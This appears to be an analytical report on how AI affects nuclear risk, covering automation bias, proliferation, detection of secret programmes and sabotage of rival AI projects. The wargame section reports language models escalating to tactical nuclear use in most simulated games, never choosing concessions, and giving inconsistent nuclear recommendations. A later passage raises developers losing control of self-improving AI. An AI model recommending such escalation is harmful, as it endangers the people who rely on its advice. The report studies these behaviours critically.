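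Explicit threats of both kinds were more believable and effective than the ambiguous one. There was also some evidence in all three samples that automation made a threat more credible or effective, although the authors call it somewhat inconsistent. Members of the public thought automated launch made an accident more likely, while the politicians did not. Automation also had a drawback for the state making the threat, because the public supported military spending more after an automated threat than after an ambiguous one.

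The participants learned about the automated system from the experimenters, but a real foreign government would have to rely on Moscow's claim that it existed and could not be switched off. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have used the system to influence opponents in this way. Even so, the experiments suggest that a government might see some advantage in automating, which weakens the assumption that none would ever want to.

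### Do people question the machine?

Most proposals leave the final decision to a person, but how much protection this gives depends on whether that person would overrule the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite having reason to doubt it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a recommendation that deserves trust because it comes from a machine.

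In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each one. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

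People changed their answers in about 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the advice came from AI, people with the least background in the technology switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI, while people with deeper knowledge learn to check it.

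These percentages include switches to correct answers, so some of the reliance on advice they measure was sensible. The participants also had nothing at stake, but trained soldiers have made similar mistakes when the stakes were far higher. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because the automated system had misidentified friendly aircraft. The way the units operated had encouraged crews to leave the system on its automatic settings.

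A nuclear warning differs from both cases. Officers would be far more reluctant to act on it, which might protect them from automation bias. They would also have seen the system be right or wrong less often, because real alarms are rare. Petrov's example is encouraging, but he was only one man, and an officer who had watched a newer system perform perfectly for 20 years might have trusted it.

### Crises played by language models

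Language models could influence a leader earlier, when staff use them to interpret a crisis or draw up options. Several researchers have therefore studied how these models handle nuclear decisions. In an early study from 2024, Max Lamparth and co-authors compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario shifted their answers. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

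In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

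The study became known for the figure of 95 per cent. Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than cities, in 95 per cent of the games (20 of 21). He gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts. Both figures are shares of games, not of the models' decisions, although AI Frontiers, like some press reports, says that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

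Full nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, which the game's random accidents then escalated to full nuclear war. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time.

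The game's rules help explain this. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning to the model that its opportunity might not come again. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. Payne did not test human players under the same rules, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the models and how much from the game.

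His finding about deadlines may matter more for launch on warning. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Still, a developer who tested the model only in games without a deadline would have misjudged it.

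Jensen and colleagues instead tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, written by two experts in international relations. The team varied the country that the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, or recommend threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

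The share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese firm Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its responses. Averaged across models, the rate of recommending either was 31 per cent when North Korea was deciding and 10 per cent when the United States was. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

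GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games for Payne but almost never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because each game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a nuclear weapon at least once in about 28 per cent of games of that length. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the set-up, such as rules that rewarded escalation and an opponent that kept escalating too. It is therefore unwise to treat either result as a forecast of what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

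The inconsistency of the answers is more informative. When asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer in every run only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The benchmark has no human baseline either, and experts also disagree with each other. But a human adviser who changes his mind can explain why, whereas a staff officer who asks a model once sees one confident answer and may not realise that asking again could produce a recommendation to make a nuclear threat.

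### Would a leader listen?

Critics think this research examines an unlikely danger. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that political leaders are far too confident in their own judgement to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or to follow its advice against their own views, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. The commentary adds that armed forces want AI for fast conventional wars with moving targets, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance.

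The argument about targets holds for cities and silos, but not for mobile launchers or submarines. The argument about leaders is stronger, and Horowitz and Kahn's results partly support it. People who had done better in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers. When the advice came from AI, the likelihood fell by about one percentage point for each extra correct answer. Confidence can therefore protect against automation bias, but a leader facing a nuclear attack would have no record of past successes to base that confidence on.

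The critics argue convincingly that no government will soon let a language model order a launch, but their case does less to rule out the indirect influence that worries Shanahan. A president who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch may still read an intelligence summary that a chatbot helped to write. The commentary itself warns that AI can mislead leaders, and says that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images.

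Simulations could better test this indirect influence by including people. Researchers could give officers the same crisis with and without a model's summary, put an error in some of the summaries, and see how often the officers notice. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of how people and models interact. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Disclosure would let a leader ask for the original evidence if there were time to read it.

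## Would competition over AI lead more states to seek nuclear weapons?

There is no public evidence that any state has sought nuclear weapons, or built more of them, because of AI. But a country that falls behind in military AI might want a bomb to make up for it, or because it no longer trusts an ally to protect it. AI might also make a bomb easier to build, and a secret programme easier or harder to find. History suggests that weakness often makes a state want nuclear weapons but also makes them harder to get.

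### Nuclear weapons as an equaliser

The main reason to expect competition over AI to spread nuclear weapons is that they could let a country deter an invasion even if it can't match its rival's drones or targeting software. But Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing if the gain in security outweighs the cost of the programme, and it has the opportunity if its enemies can't credibly threaten to attack before the bomb is ready.

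Military weakness increases the willingness but reduces the opportunity. Suppose a country's rival acquires AI-guided weapons that could defeat its army in a week. The country now has more reason to want a bomb, but the rival can also attack its nuclear plants at less risk. Debs and Monteiro conclude that among states without allies, only those that are both seriously threatened and fairly strong get nuclear weapons. Weak states without protection might benefit most, but their enemies can stop them. (Whether bombing a nuclear programme stops it for long is a separate question.)

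In theory, a weak state could escape this trap by building a bomb in secret and revealing it once finished. Debs and Monteiro write that this has never happened, and they consider it highly improbable given existing surveillance and inspections. That judgement would have to change if AI made nuclear programmes much easier to hide.

States that already have nuclear weapons don't face the same obstacle. In the 1950s NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in a war because it expected Soviet troops to outnumber its own. Russia came to rely more on its nuclear arsenal when its conventional forces declined in the 1990s. Falling behind in AI is therefore more likely to change the plans of existing nuclear powers than to lead other states to acquire nuclear weapons.

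### Four Cold War cases

The Soviet Union had a small nuclear programme during the Second World War and expanded it greatly after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. It tested its first bomb four years later. This is the clearest case of a state racing to catch up with a rival's new technology, but that technology was the bomb itself. The Soviet Union also had a very large army in Europe, so attacking it would have brought heavy losses. Some senior American officials argued for striking before the Soviet bomb was ready, according to Debs and Monteiro, but the United States never did so.

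Pakistan fits the idea of an equaliser better. In December 1971 it lost a war to India, and its eastern half became Bangladesh. The new president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, began the weapons programme within weeks. India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, came more than two years later and gave Pakistan another reason to continue. In 1974 Bhutto, by then prime minister, said Pakistan would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme if it were "satisfied with our security requirements in conventional armaments". He may have been bargaining, since he wanted the United States to sell Pakistan weapons again. Pakistan was weaker than India but had partners, and in the 1980s the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

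South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops. It feared an attack from North Korea and had less confidence in American protection than before. It planned to buy a plant from France for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, but gave up the plan after the United States put pressure on both countries.

Taiwan's programme followed China's first nuclear test in 1964, and the island was losing American diplomatic support. The United States forced Taiwan to stop suspicious work in the 1970s and shut down a renewed effort in 1988. Debs and Monteiro describe how Washington has more generally discouraged allies from seeking nuclear weapons by promising more protection or threatening to withdraw it. Both methods work only if the ally values that protection.

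Each of the four responded to a particular danger, such as a lost war, an enemy's bomb or the departure of friendly troops, rather than to a rival's general lead in technology. A lead in AI would probably have a similar effect only once it produced a danger that visible. If AI-directed drones destroyed a country's army in a few days, its government might decide, as Bhutto did in 1972, that it needed nuclear weapons. A rival's higher score on a benchmark would be much less likely to have that effect.

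### What the statistical studies measured

*The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) uses a data set that divides nuclear proliferation into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. It uses hazard models to estimate how a country's circumstances change its chance of moving to a new stage in a given year. Proliferation was strongly associated with the level of economic development, external threats, the lack of a great power's security guarantee and weak ties to the world economy.

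In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Jo and Gartzke analysed having a nuclear weapons programme separately from having weapons. They found that security concerns and technological capability helped explain which states started programmes, while security concerns, economic capability and domestic politics helped explain which states had weapons. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Monteiro and Debs examined the historical cases one by one and coded how threatened each state was, how strong it was compared with its adversaries and how much protection its allies gave.

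These studies give some support to the idea that insecure states seek nuclear weapons, but much less to the idea that technologically backward ones do. Jo and Gartzke's result suggests that backwardness is an obstacle, because a state needs engineers and industry to start a programme. The evidence on conventional military weakness is mixed, since weakness makes a state want a bomb more but also makes it easier for others to stop. Nobody has tested whether inferiority in AI leads states to seek nuclear weapons, and it would be a poor predictor by itself, because almost every country is behind the United States and China.

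The results are also less reliable than they look. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) retested the variables that such studies use and found that most don't explain the pattern of proliferation well, and even fewer improve predictions. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, largely accepted his criticism. Proliferation is hard to explain and predict partly because it is so rare. Ten states have built nuclear weapons since 1945, about one every eight years, so someone who predicted each year that no new state would build them would have been right about seven times out of eight.

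The reasons states seek nuclear weapons may also have changed. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that most studies assume the same causes operated in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to obtain and states have created rules against its spread. AI could be another such change, so the Cold War cases are a limited guide to its effects.

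### Allies who doubt their protector

Some of the countries most able to build a bomb are American allies, such as Japan and South Korea. The United States promises to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This promise has given them less reason to acquire their own, but it is now under strain. IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, a commentary from an Indian defence institute, notes that in March 2025 President Trump said he would not defend NATO members that didn't pay enough. The Pentagon has also said it wants a "more limited" role in defending South Korea.

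Public support for building a nuclear bomb is strong in South Korea, according to IDSA. Most Japanese still support their country's policy of not making, owning or hosting nuclear weapons, but influential figures want to review it. European governments have so far looked for a second protector rather than seeking their own nuclear weapons. In March 2026 France announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which Germany, Poland and five other countries will host French aircraft with a nuclear role.

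IDSA attributes these doubts to Trump's statements and the growth of China's arsenal, not to AI. But AI could add to them. If China's armed forces used AI well enough to threaten American bases and ships in Asia, South Korea and Japan might doubt that the United States would risk a war to defend them.

A stronger American position in AI could instead discourage allies from seeking nuclear weapons. Allies have long wondered whether an American president would risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to defend Seoul. If AI helped the United States find Chinese or North Korean missiles, or shoot them down, the country would face less retaliation and its promise to defend allies would be easier to believe. But the same capability would alarm China and North Korea, which might build more nuclear weapons in response.

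### What AI could add to a weapons programme

A state that wants a bomb has to design it, obtain the fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) and turn that material into a working weapon. AI could help with much of the desk work, such as running calculations and simulations, planning factories and finding suppliers. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, worry most that AI could replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experienced engineers have but rarely write down. A language model might guide less experienced staff through problems that once needed a specialist.

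A language model can't enrich uranium, which takes a plant with many specialised machines, a supply of uranium and people who can keep everything running. AI might help engineers run such a plant more efficiently, and Allison and Herzog note that 3D printing could let a state make some parts that export controls now stop it from importing. The state would still need raw materials, buildings and time.

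Design has also been a smaller obstacle for governments than for amateurs. The United States designed its first bombs with desk calculators and punched-card machines, and North Korea tested its first in 2006, long before modern language models. AI would most help those with the least expertise, but a group without nuclear physicists is unlikely to have an enrichment plant either. A state with a civilian nuclear industry may already have both, so AI might only save it some time.

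The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, whom Allison and Herzog cite, doubts that states would find new technologies easy to use in nuclear programmes. In the past, complicated equipment, missing skills and weak institutions slowed many states down. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is a general-purpose commercial product, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones helped the army start its drone operations. The comparison works better for software than for factories, because Ukraine could buy large numbers of cheap drones, but states cannot buy enriched uranium that way.

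Much of this help would become available even without rivalry between states. Allison and Herzog explain that companies want models that are good at mathematics, programming and science because customers will pay for them, and some of those skills are useful for weapons. Competition could make the problem worse if companies cut safety testing short to release a model sooner, or if governments supplied advanced AI to friendly countries without asking how they would use it.

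### Finding secret programmes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, checks records and installs cameras and seals to reveal tampering. States also use their own satellites and spies, and sometimes share what they learn with the agency. These methods focus on fissile material because its production is hard to hide. Assembling a weapon is much easier to hide because it can be done in a small laboratory.

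AI can help inspectors search large amounts of data. Allison and Herzog describe software that looks for suspicious purchases in trade and shipping records, and satellites that measure the heat from reactors or enrichment plants. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Spotting nuclear sites automatically is still difficult, partly because states disguise them.

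Even software that makes many mistakes could be useful here. Suppose it examines 100,000 industrial sites, one of which is a secret enrichment plant, and wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent sites. It would produce about 100 false leads. That many false alarms would be disastrous for a missile warning system, but analysts looking for an enrichment plant have months to check each lead.

A state building nuclear weapons in secret can use AI too. It could test how its factory would look from above, or plan purchases so that no single order attracted attention. Whether a state tries to hide a weapons programme depends partly on its chance of success. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hedge (build up civilian technology and put off the decision), hide (build a weapon in secret) and sprint (build one openly and fast). Better detection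 should discourage states from hiding, but they could then either sprint or give up.

Detection of secret nuclear programmes has usually improved after a failure. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had an extensive programme that inspectors had largely missed. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives it wider access in states that accept it. Later discoveries about the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, led to better tracking of trade. Allison and Herzog fear that reacting to crises will be too slow if commercial AI improves every few months.

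Rivalry between the great powers could further slow the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which depends on governments to fund it, share intelligence and put pressure on states that cheat. If the United States and China distrust each other's software, each may not accept findings about a third country that rely on the other's.

### Allison and Herzog's race between hiding and finding

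Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this contest. It gives one score to "proliferation-enabling technologies", which include AI, 3D printing and simulation software, and another to "detection-enhancing technologies", which include satellites, sensors and inspection methods. The Relative Advantage Index is the first score minus the second. A positive number means that a state hiding a programme has the advantage.

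The scores have no natural unit. Allison and Herzog judge that detection is well ahead of hiding today, so they set hiding at 20 and detection at 50 in 2025, and the index starts at −30. Hiding then follows an S-shaped curve, growing fast before levelling off near a ceiling of 120. Detection jumps by 5 points after three years and by 4 after seven. They also test a crash programme (a "moonshot") for detection, with more precise sensors and three jumps of 10 to 12 points over six years.

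A further formula converts the index into the chance that the world will detect a secret programme. Using its ordinary settings, the chances at different values are:

| Who is ahead | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Detection by 30 points | Over 99.9% |
| Detection by 5 points | 89% |
| Neither | 55% |
| Hiding by 5 points | 21% |
| Hiding by 20 points | 10% |

A ten-point change near the middle of the curve therefore affects the chance of detection far more than the first 20 points of lost advantage, so the results depend mainly on when hiding overtakes detection. The starting point also favours the detectors. Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the curve to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions of nuclear material, but at the gap they assume for today, their formula makes detection almost certain.

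The model's last input is how often states start secret nuclear weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten advanced countries each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting one, or 5 per cent per year in total. In some versions, the rate can rise to as much as four times that when hiding is far ahead of detection, because more governments are tempted to try. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

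| Doubling time of hiding technology | Ordinary detection | Crash programme | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Crash programme, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

These are the chances of an undetected attempt, not of a finished bomb, because an attempt can still fail for lack of money, skill or uranium. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection could contain the danger if AI advances at a moderate pace. If AI advances very fast, they think governments would have to control the technology itself or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

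### How much of the result is judgement?

Allison and Herzog chose nearly all the important numbers by judgement, and they say clearly that the index is meant to organise thinking, not to predict outcomes. The 76 per cent figure depends heavily on those choices. If the rate of attempts stayed at 5 per cent per year, the chance of an undetected attempt in ten years would be only 36 per cent, even if hiding had been far ahead of detection from the first day. The rest of the 76 per cent comes from the assumption that up to four times as many states would try. Halving the assumed rate of attempts would reduce the figure to about 51 per cent.

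Allison and Herzog check their assumed rate against history by counting four secret programmes that other countries uncovered between 1991 and 2024. Leaving out two that began before 1991, they get about 6 per cent per year, close to their assumption. But the count misses programmes that nobody found and includes cases with strong political causes, such as Syria and Iran. They also apply the rate to a different group of ten countries.

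The fastest scenario also makes the large assumption that a state's overall ability to hide a weapons programme doubles every seven months, a rate that comes from measurements of AI capabilities. An AI that becomes twice as good at programming doesn't make an enrichment plant half as visible. Allison and Herzog try to allow for material limits by capping the hiding score at 120, and they test caps between 100 and 140. All of these are well above detection's highest score, which is 59 normally and 82 with the crash programme. Hiding therefore always overtakes detection eventually, and they never test the possibility that physical limits keep detection permanently ahead.

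In the top row, where AI progress is slow, the crash programme seems to remove almost all the risk, but the model covers only ten years. Its formula implies that hiding would overtake detection about four months after that period ends, unless detection improved again. In the fastest scenario, the crash programme delays this point by only about four months, from roughly 13 months after the start to 17.

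One of the paper's policy claims also conflicts with its equations. In the model, the world always has at least a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme. Allison and Herzog write that raising this minimum to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the scenarios with explosive AI growth. But in their formula, that change would reduce the expected number of undetected attempts by only about 6 per cent, because the share that escapes detection would drop from 90 to 85 per cent.

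The model is still useful for identifying which beliefs matter. If fissile material remains the bottleneck, there is little reason to accept the fast scenario, however much AI improves. There is more reason to worry, and to improve detection before a crisis, if AI is likely to make a whole programme smaller and less visible.

### China and the growth of existing arsenals

SIPRI estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, almost double its 2020 estimate of 320. IDSA writes that the number tripled, from approximately 200 in 2020 to 600, but this appears to combine two sources. The Pentagon's 2020 estimate was a little over 200.

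Forecasts vary just as much. IDSA expects China to reach around 1,500 warheads "soon" if it stays on its present path. SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose by about 100 warheads in 2024 but by about 20 in 2025. From 620, China would need about nine years to reach 1,500 at the faster rate and 44 at the slower one. Outsiders don't know the true numbers, so small changes in an estimate may reflect new information as much as new warheads.

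China's reasons for expanding its nuclear arsenal are also uncertain, as Perry World House noted after a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026. China may want to be sure it could retaliate against the United States, which has been improving its missile defences and precision weapons for decades. It may also hope that a larger arsenal might discourage Washington from defending Taiwan. China's leaders may want an arsenal that matches their country's status, or a stronger position in future arms control talks. These explanations could all be true, and the Chinese government has not explained its reasons in detail.

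AI fits the first explanation best, because Chinese analysts have worried since at least 2018 that it could help the United States find China's missiles. However, much of China's nuclear build-up began before the current competition over AI. Satellite images showed large new fields of missile silos in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released and the United States restricted chip exports to China.

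The more than 300 new silos in China make more sense as a way to force an attacker to use many warheads, or to launch quickly on warning, than as a way to hide from AI tracking. Satellites can map silos without advanced AI, so a country that mainly feared AI tracking would probably spend more on mobile launchers, decoys and submarines. China has invested in some of these too, and empty silos can serve as decoys.

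France's planned build-up also seems to have little to do with AI. President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal to strengthen the security of other European countries.

Existing nuclear powers could respond to a future fear of AI more easily than a state seeking its first nuclear weapon could. The United States can add warheads to missiles it already has, and China has silos it could fill. Neither would have to build a secret enrichment plant or worry that a rival would bomb it before the first weapon was ready.

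## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme to stop it getting ahead?

A state building its first nuclear bomb has to worry that an enemy will attack before it finishes. A country close to building superintelligence might face the same danger. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it getting ahead, so the debate rests on theories of war, games and the judgement of a few specialists. An open military attack on a nuclear-armed rival looks unlikely. Covert sabotage seems more plausible, because it costs less and the attacker can deny it.

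### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. James Fearon argued in 1995 that states may fight anyway if they can't trust each other to keep to the settlement, which is called the commitment problem. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large shift in power can cause this problem even when both sides are fully informed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI.

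In the simplest version, two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A would win a war today with probability p1, but its rival B is developing AI that will cut this probability to p2. War would cost the two states cA and cB. If A fights now, it can expect p1 − cA. If it waits, the most B will ever concede is p2 + cB, because B would rather fight than give up more. A therefore does better by fighting now if:

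p1 − p2 > cA + cB

A attacks if the fall in its chance of winning is larger than both sides' combined costs of war. Suppose, for illustration, that A's chance of winning falls from p1 = 0.5 to p2 = 0.1 and war costs each side 0.05. Fighting now is worth 0.45 to A, while the best deal it can hope for later is worth 0.15. B could promise more, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

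Nuclear weapons change the result. If attacking now creates a probability q of a nuclear war in which A would lose 5, the attack is worth 0.45 − 5q to A. Attacking is then A's better option only if q is below 6 per cent. The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Attack pays only if the risk of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|
| The original example | 6% |
| A will still be able to threaten B with nuclear war later | 3% |
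| There is only an even chance that AI will shift the balance | 2% |
| AI cuts A's chance of winning to 0.4 instead of 0.1 | Never pays |

In the second row, a later war carries the same nuclear risk and also costs B 5. B would then concede more to avoid it, which gives A less reason to fight now. Fearon's argument that AI is unlikely to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power is therefore also an argument against preventive war, as long as leaders believe it.

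Patell and Guest explain why the rising state would struggle to reassure its rival. The penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but be trivial once AI has made the state far richer and stronger. The leaders who made the promise may also have been replaced by then.

But reassurance doesn't have to be perfect. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If China gave each of these an independent 50 per cent chance, it would put the chance of the outcome it feared at one in eight. In the example, the expected fall in its chance of winning would then be 0.05, which is less than what it would lose from even a non-nuclear war.

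The rising state may not be trying to get ahead. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. A breakthrough by an American company could therefore alarm the Chinese government even if the US government had no plans for it.

### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned this fear into a strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), takes its name from the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War and relies on the threat of sabotage to stop bids for AI dominance. The argument has four premises:

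1. A rival with sole control of superintelligence would threaten other states' survival.
2. Those states can see the project coming.
3. They can disable it.
4. The victim will limit its retaliation.

They present MAIM as both a forecast and a recommendation. They think states would behave roughly like this anyway, and that governments can make it less dangerous by agreeing on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They stress that MAIM does not copy nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM instead threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

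### Would a rival's superintelligence threaten a state's survival?

Hendrycks and Khoja think the greatest danger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors. A country that achieved this might turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, then design new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Even its allies might be afraid, because the developer could lose control of the resulting AI systems.

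Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI began improving itself. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, questions whether progress will be that sudden. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects it to come in many small steps and to reach some fields much later than others. Scientists would still have to check discoveries, and factories would have to make new weapons. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would first have to put the technology to use.

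The speed of the change matters in the model too. Suppose AI reduced A's chance of winning by 0.05 a year for eight years, instead of by 0.4 all at once. Each year's drop would be smaller than what the two states would together lose by fighting, so B could compensate A a little at a time and both would do better than in a war. Mazarr's objection is therefore strong, but it depends on leaders also believing that the change will be gradual. He thinks they do now, and that most reports suggest Chinese experts don't see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching.

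### Could a state see the danger in time?

A state has to recognise a dangerous AI project before it can sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new model design that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been monitoring Chinese AI for years.

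Satellite images can show how many data centres a country has, but not whether it has developed a better algorithm. Arnold adds that the work may be spread across many laboratories, and that a country might pretend to be further behind than it is. Spying could make matters worse, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

A government that thinks missing a breakthrough would let a rival dominate it permanently has reason to act on weak evidence. The rival knows this and may strike first. In the essays by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertain period before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because haste already leads companies to neglect safety and security.

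Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility into rivals' AI programmes makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, leaving time to react, and want states to develop inspections of each other's data centres. But a policy of sabotage makes each mistake more dangerous. If American officials misread a Chinese cloud project as a threat, they might attack it under MAIM, whereas without that policy they might only spend more on their own AI.

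### Could sabotage stop the project?

Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in large buildings that give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that developers can't easily put these buildings underground, that most laboratories have poor security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. Mazarr's later essay repeats their objection that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

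Mazarr's objection matters more if the attacker wants a long delay. Hackers might spoil one training run just by corrupting its software, or saboteurs by cutting the power to one site, but the developer could repair the damage or move the work elsewhere. Stopping a national programme for years would take a much wider attack, which is the kind his objection rules out.

Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and his co-authors argued that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape attack. David Abecassis similarly argued that sabotage would hurt a determined rival too little to deter it.

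Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can aim their threats at especially risky methods, such as a recursion. A state that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its AI industry, while one that used them might lose much more. This largely answers the objection, provided outsiders can tell a recursion from ordinary AI-assisted research.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) offers some indirect support for the idea that the threat of sabotage could slow an AI race. In its mathematical model, the risk of a disaster that would hit both sides equally doesn't slow the race, because a state that waits still suffers if its rival causes the disaster. A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys unsafe AI can slow the race. Tan has legal liability in mind, but sabotage would also fall mainly on one side.

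### Would the conflict stay limited?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a series of increasingly severe actions, from spying and covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. They also want governments to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. This borrows from "city avoidance", a Cold War idea for sparing cities in a nuclear war. Remote sites would weaken both the victim's reasons to retaliate and the attacker's reasons to hold back.

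Distance makes a missile strike, the most severe form of attack, especially dangerous. A Chinese missile able to reach a data centre in the middle of the United States would probably be of a type that normally carries a nuclear warhead, and American officers couldn't be sure that this one carried a conventional warhead instead. A cyber operation or a fire at a power substation would be much less likely to be mistaken for a nuclear attack.

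The two sides would also need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold for one, and he and his co-authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Abecassis argued that a recursion, in which AI speeds up its own development, might be over within days or weeks, too quickly to serve as a warning.

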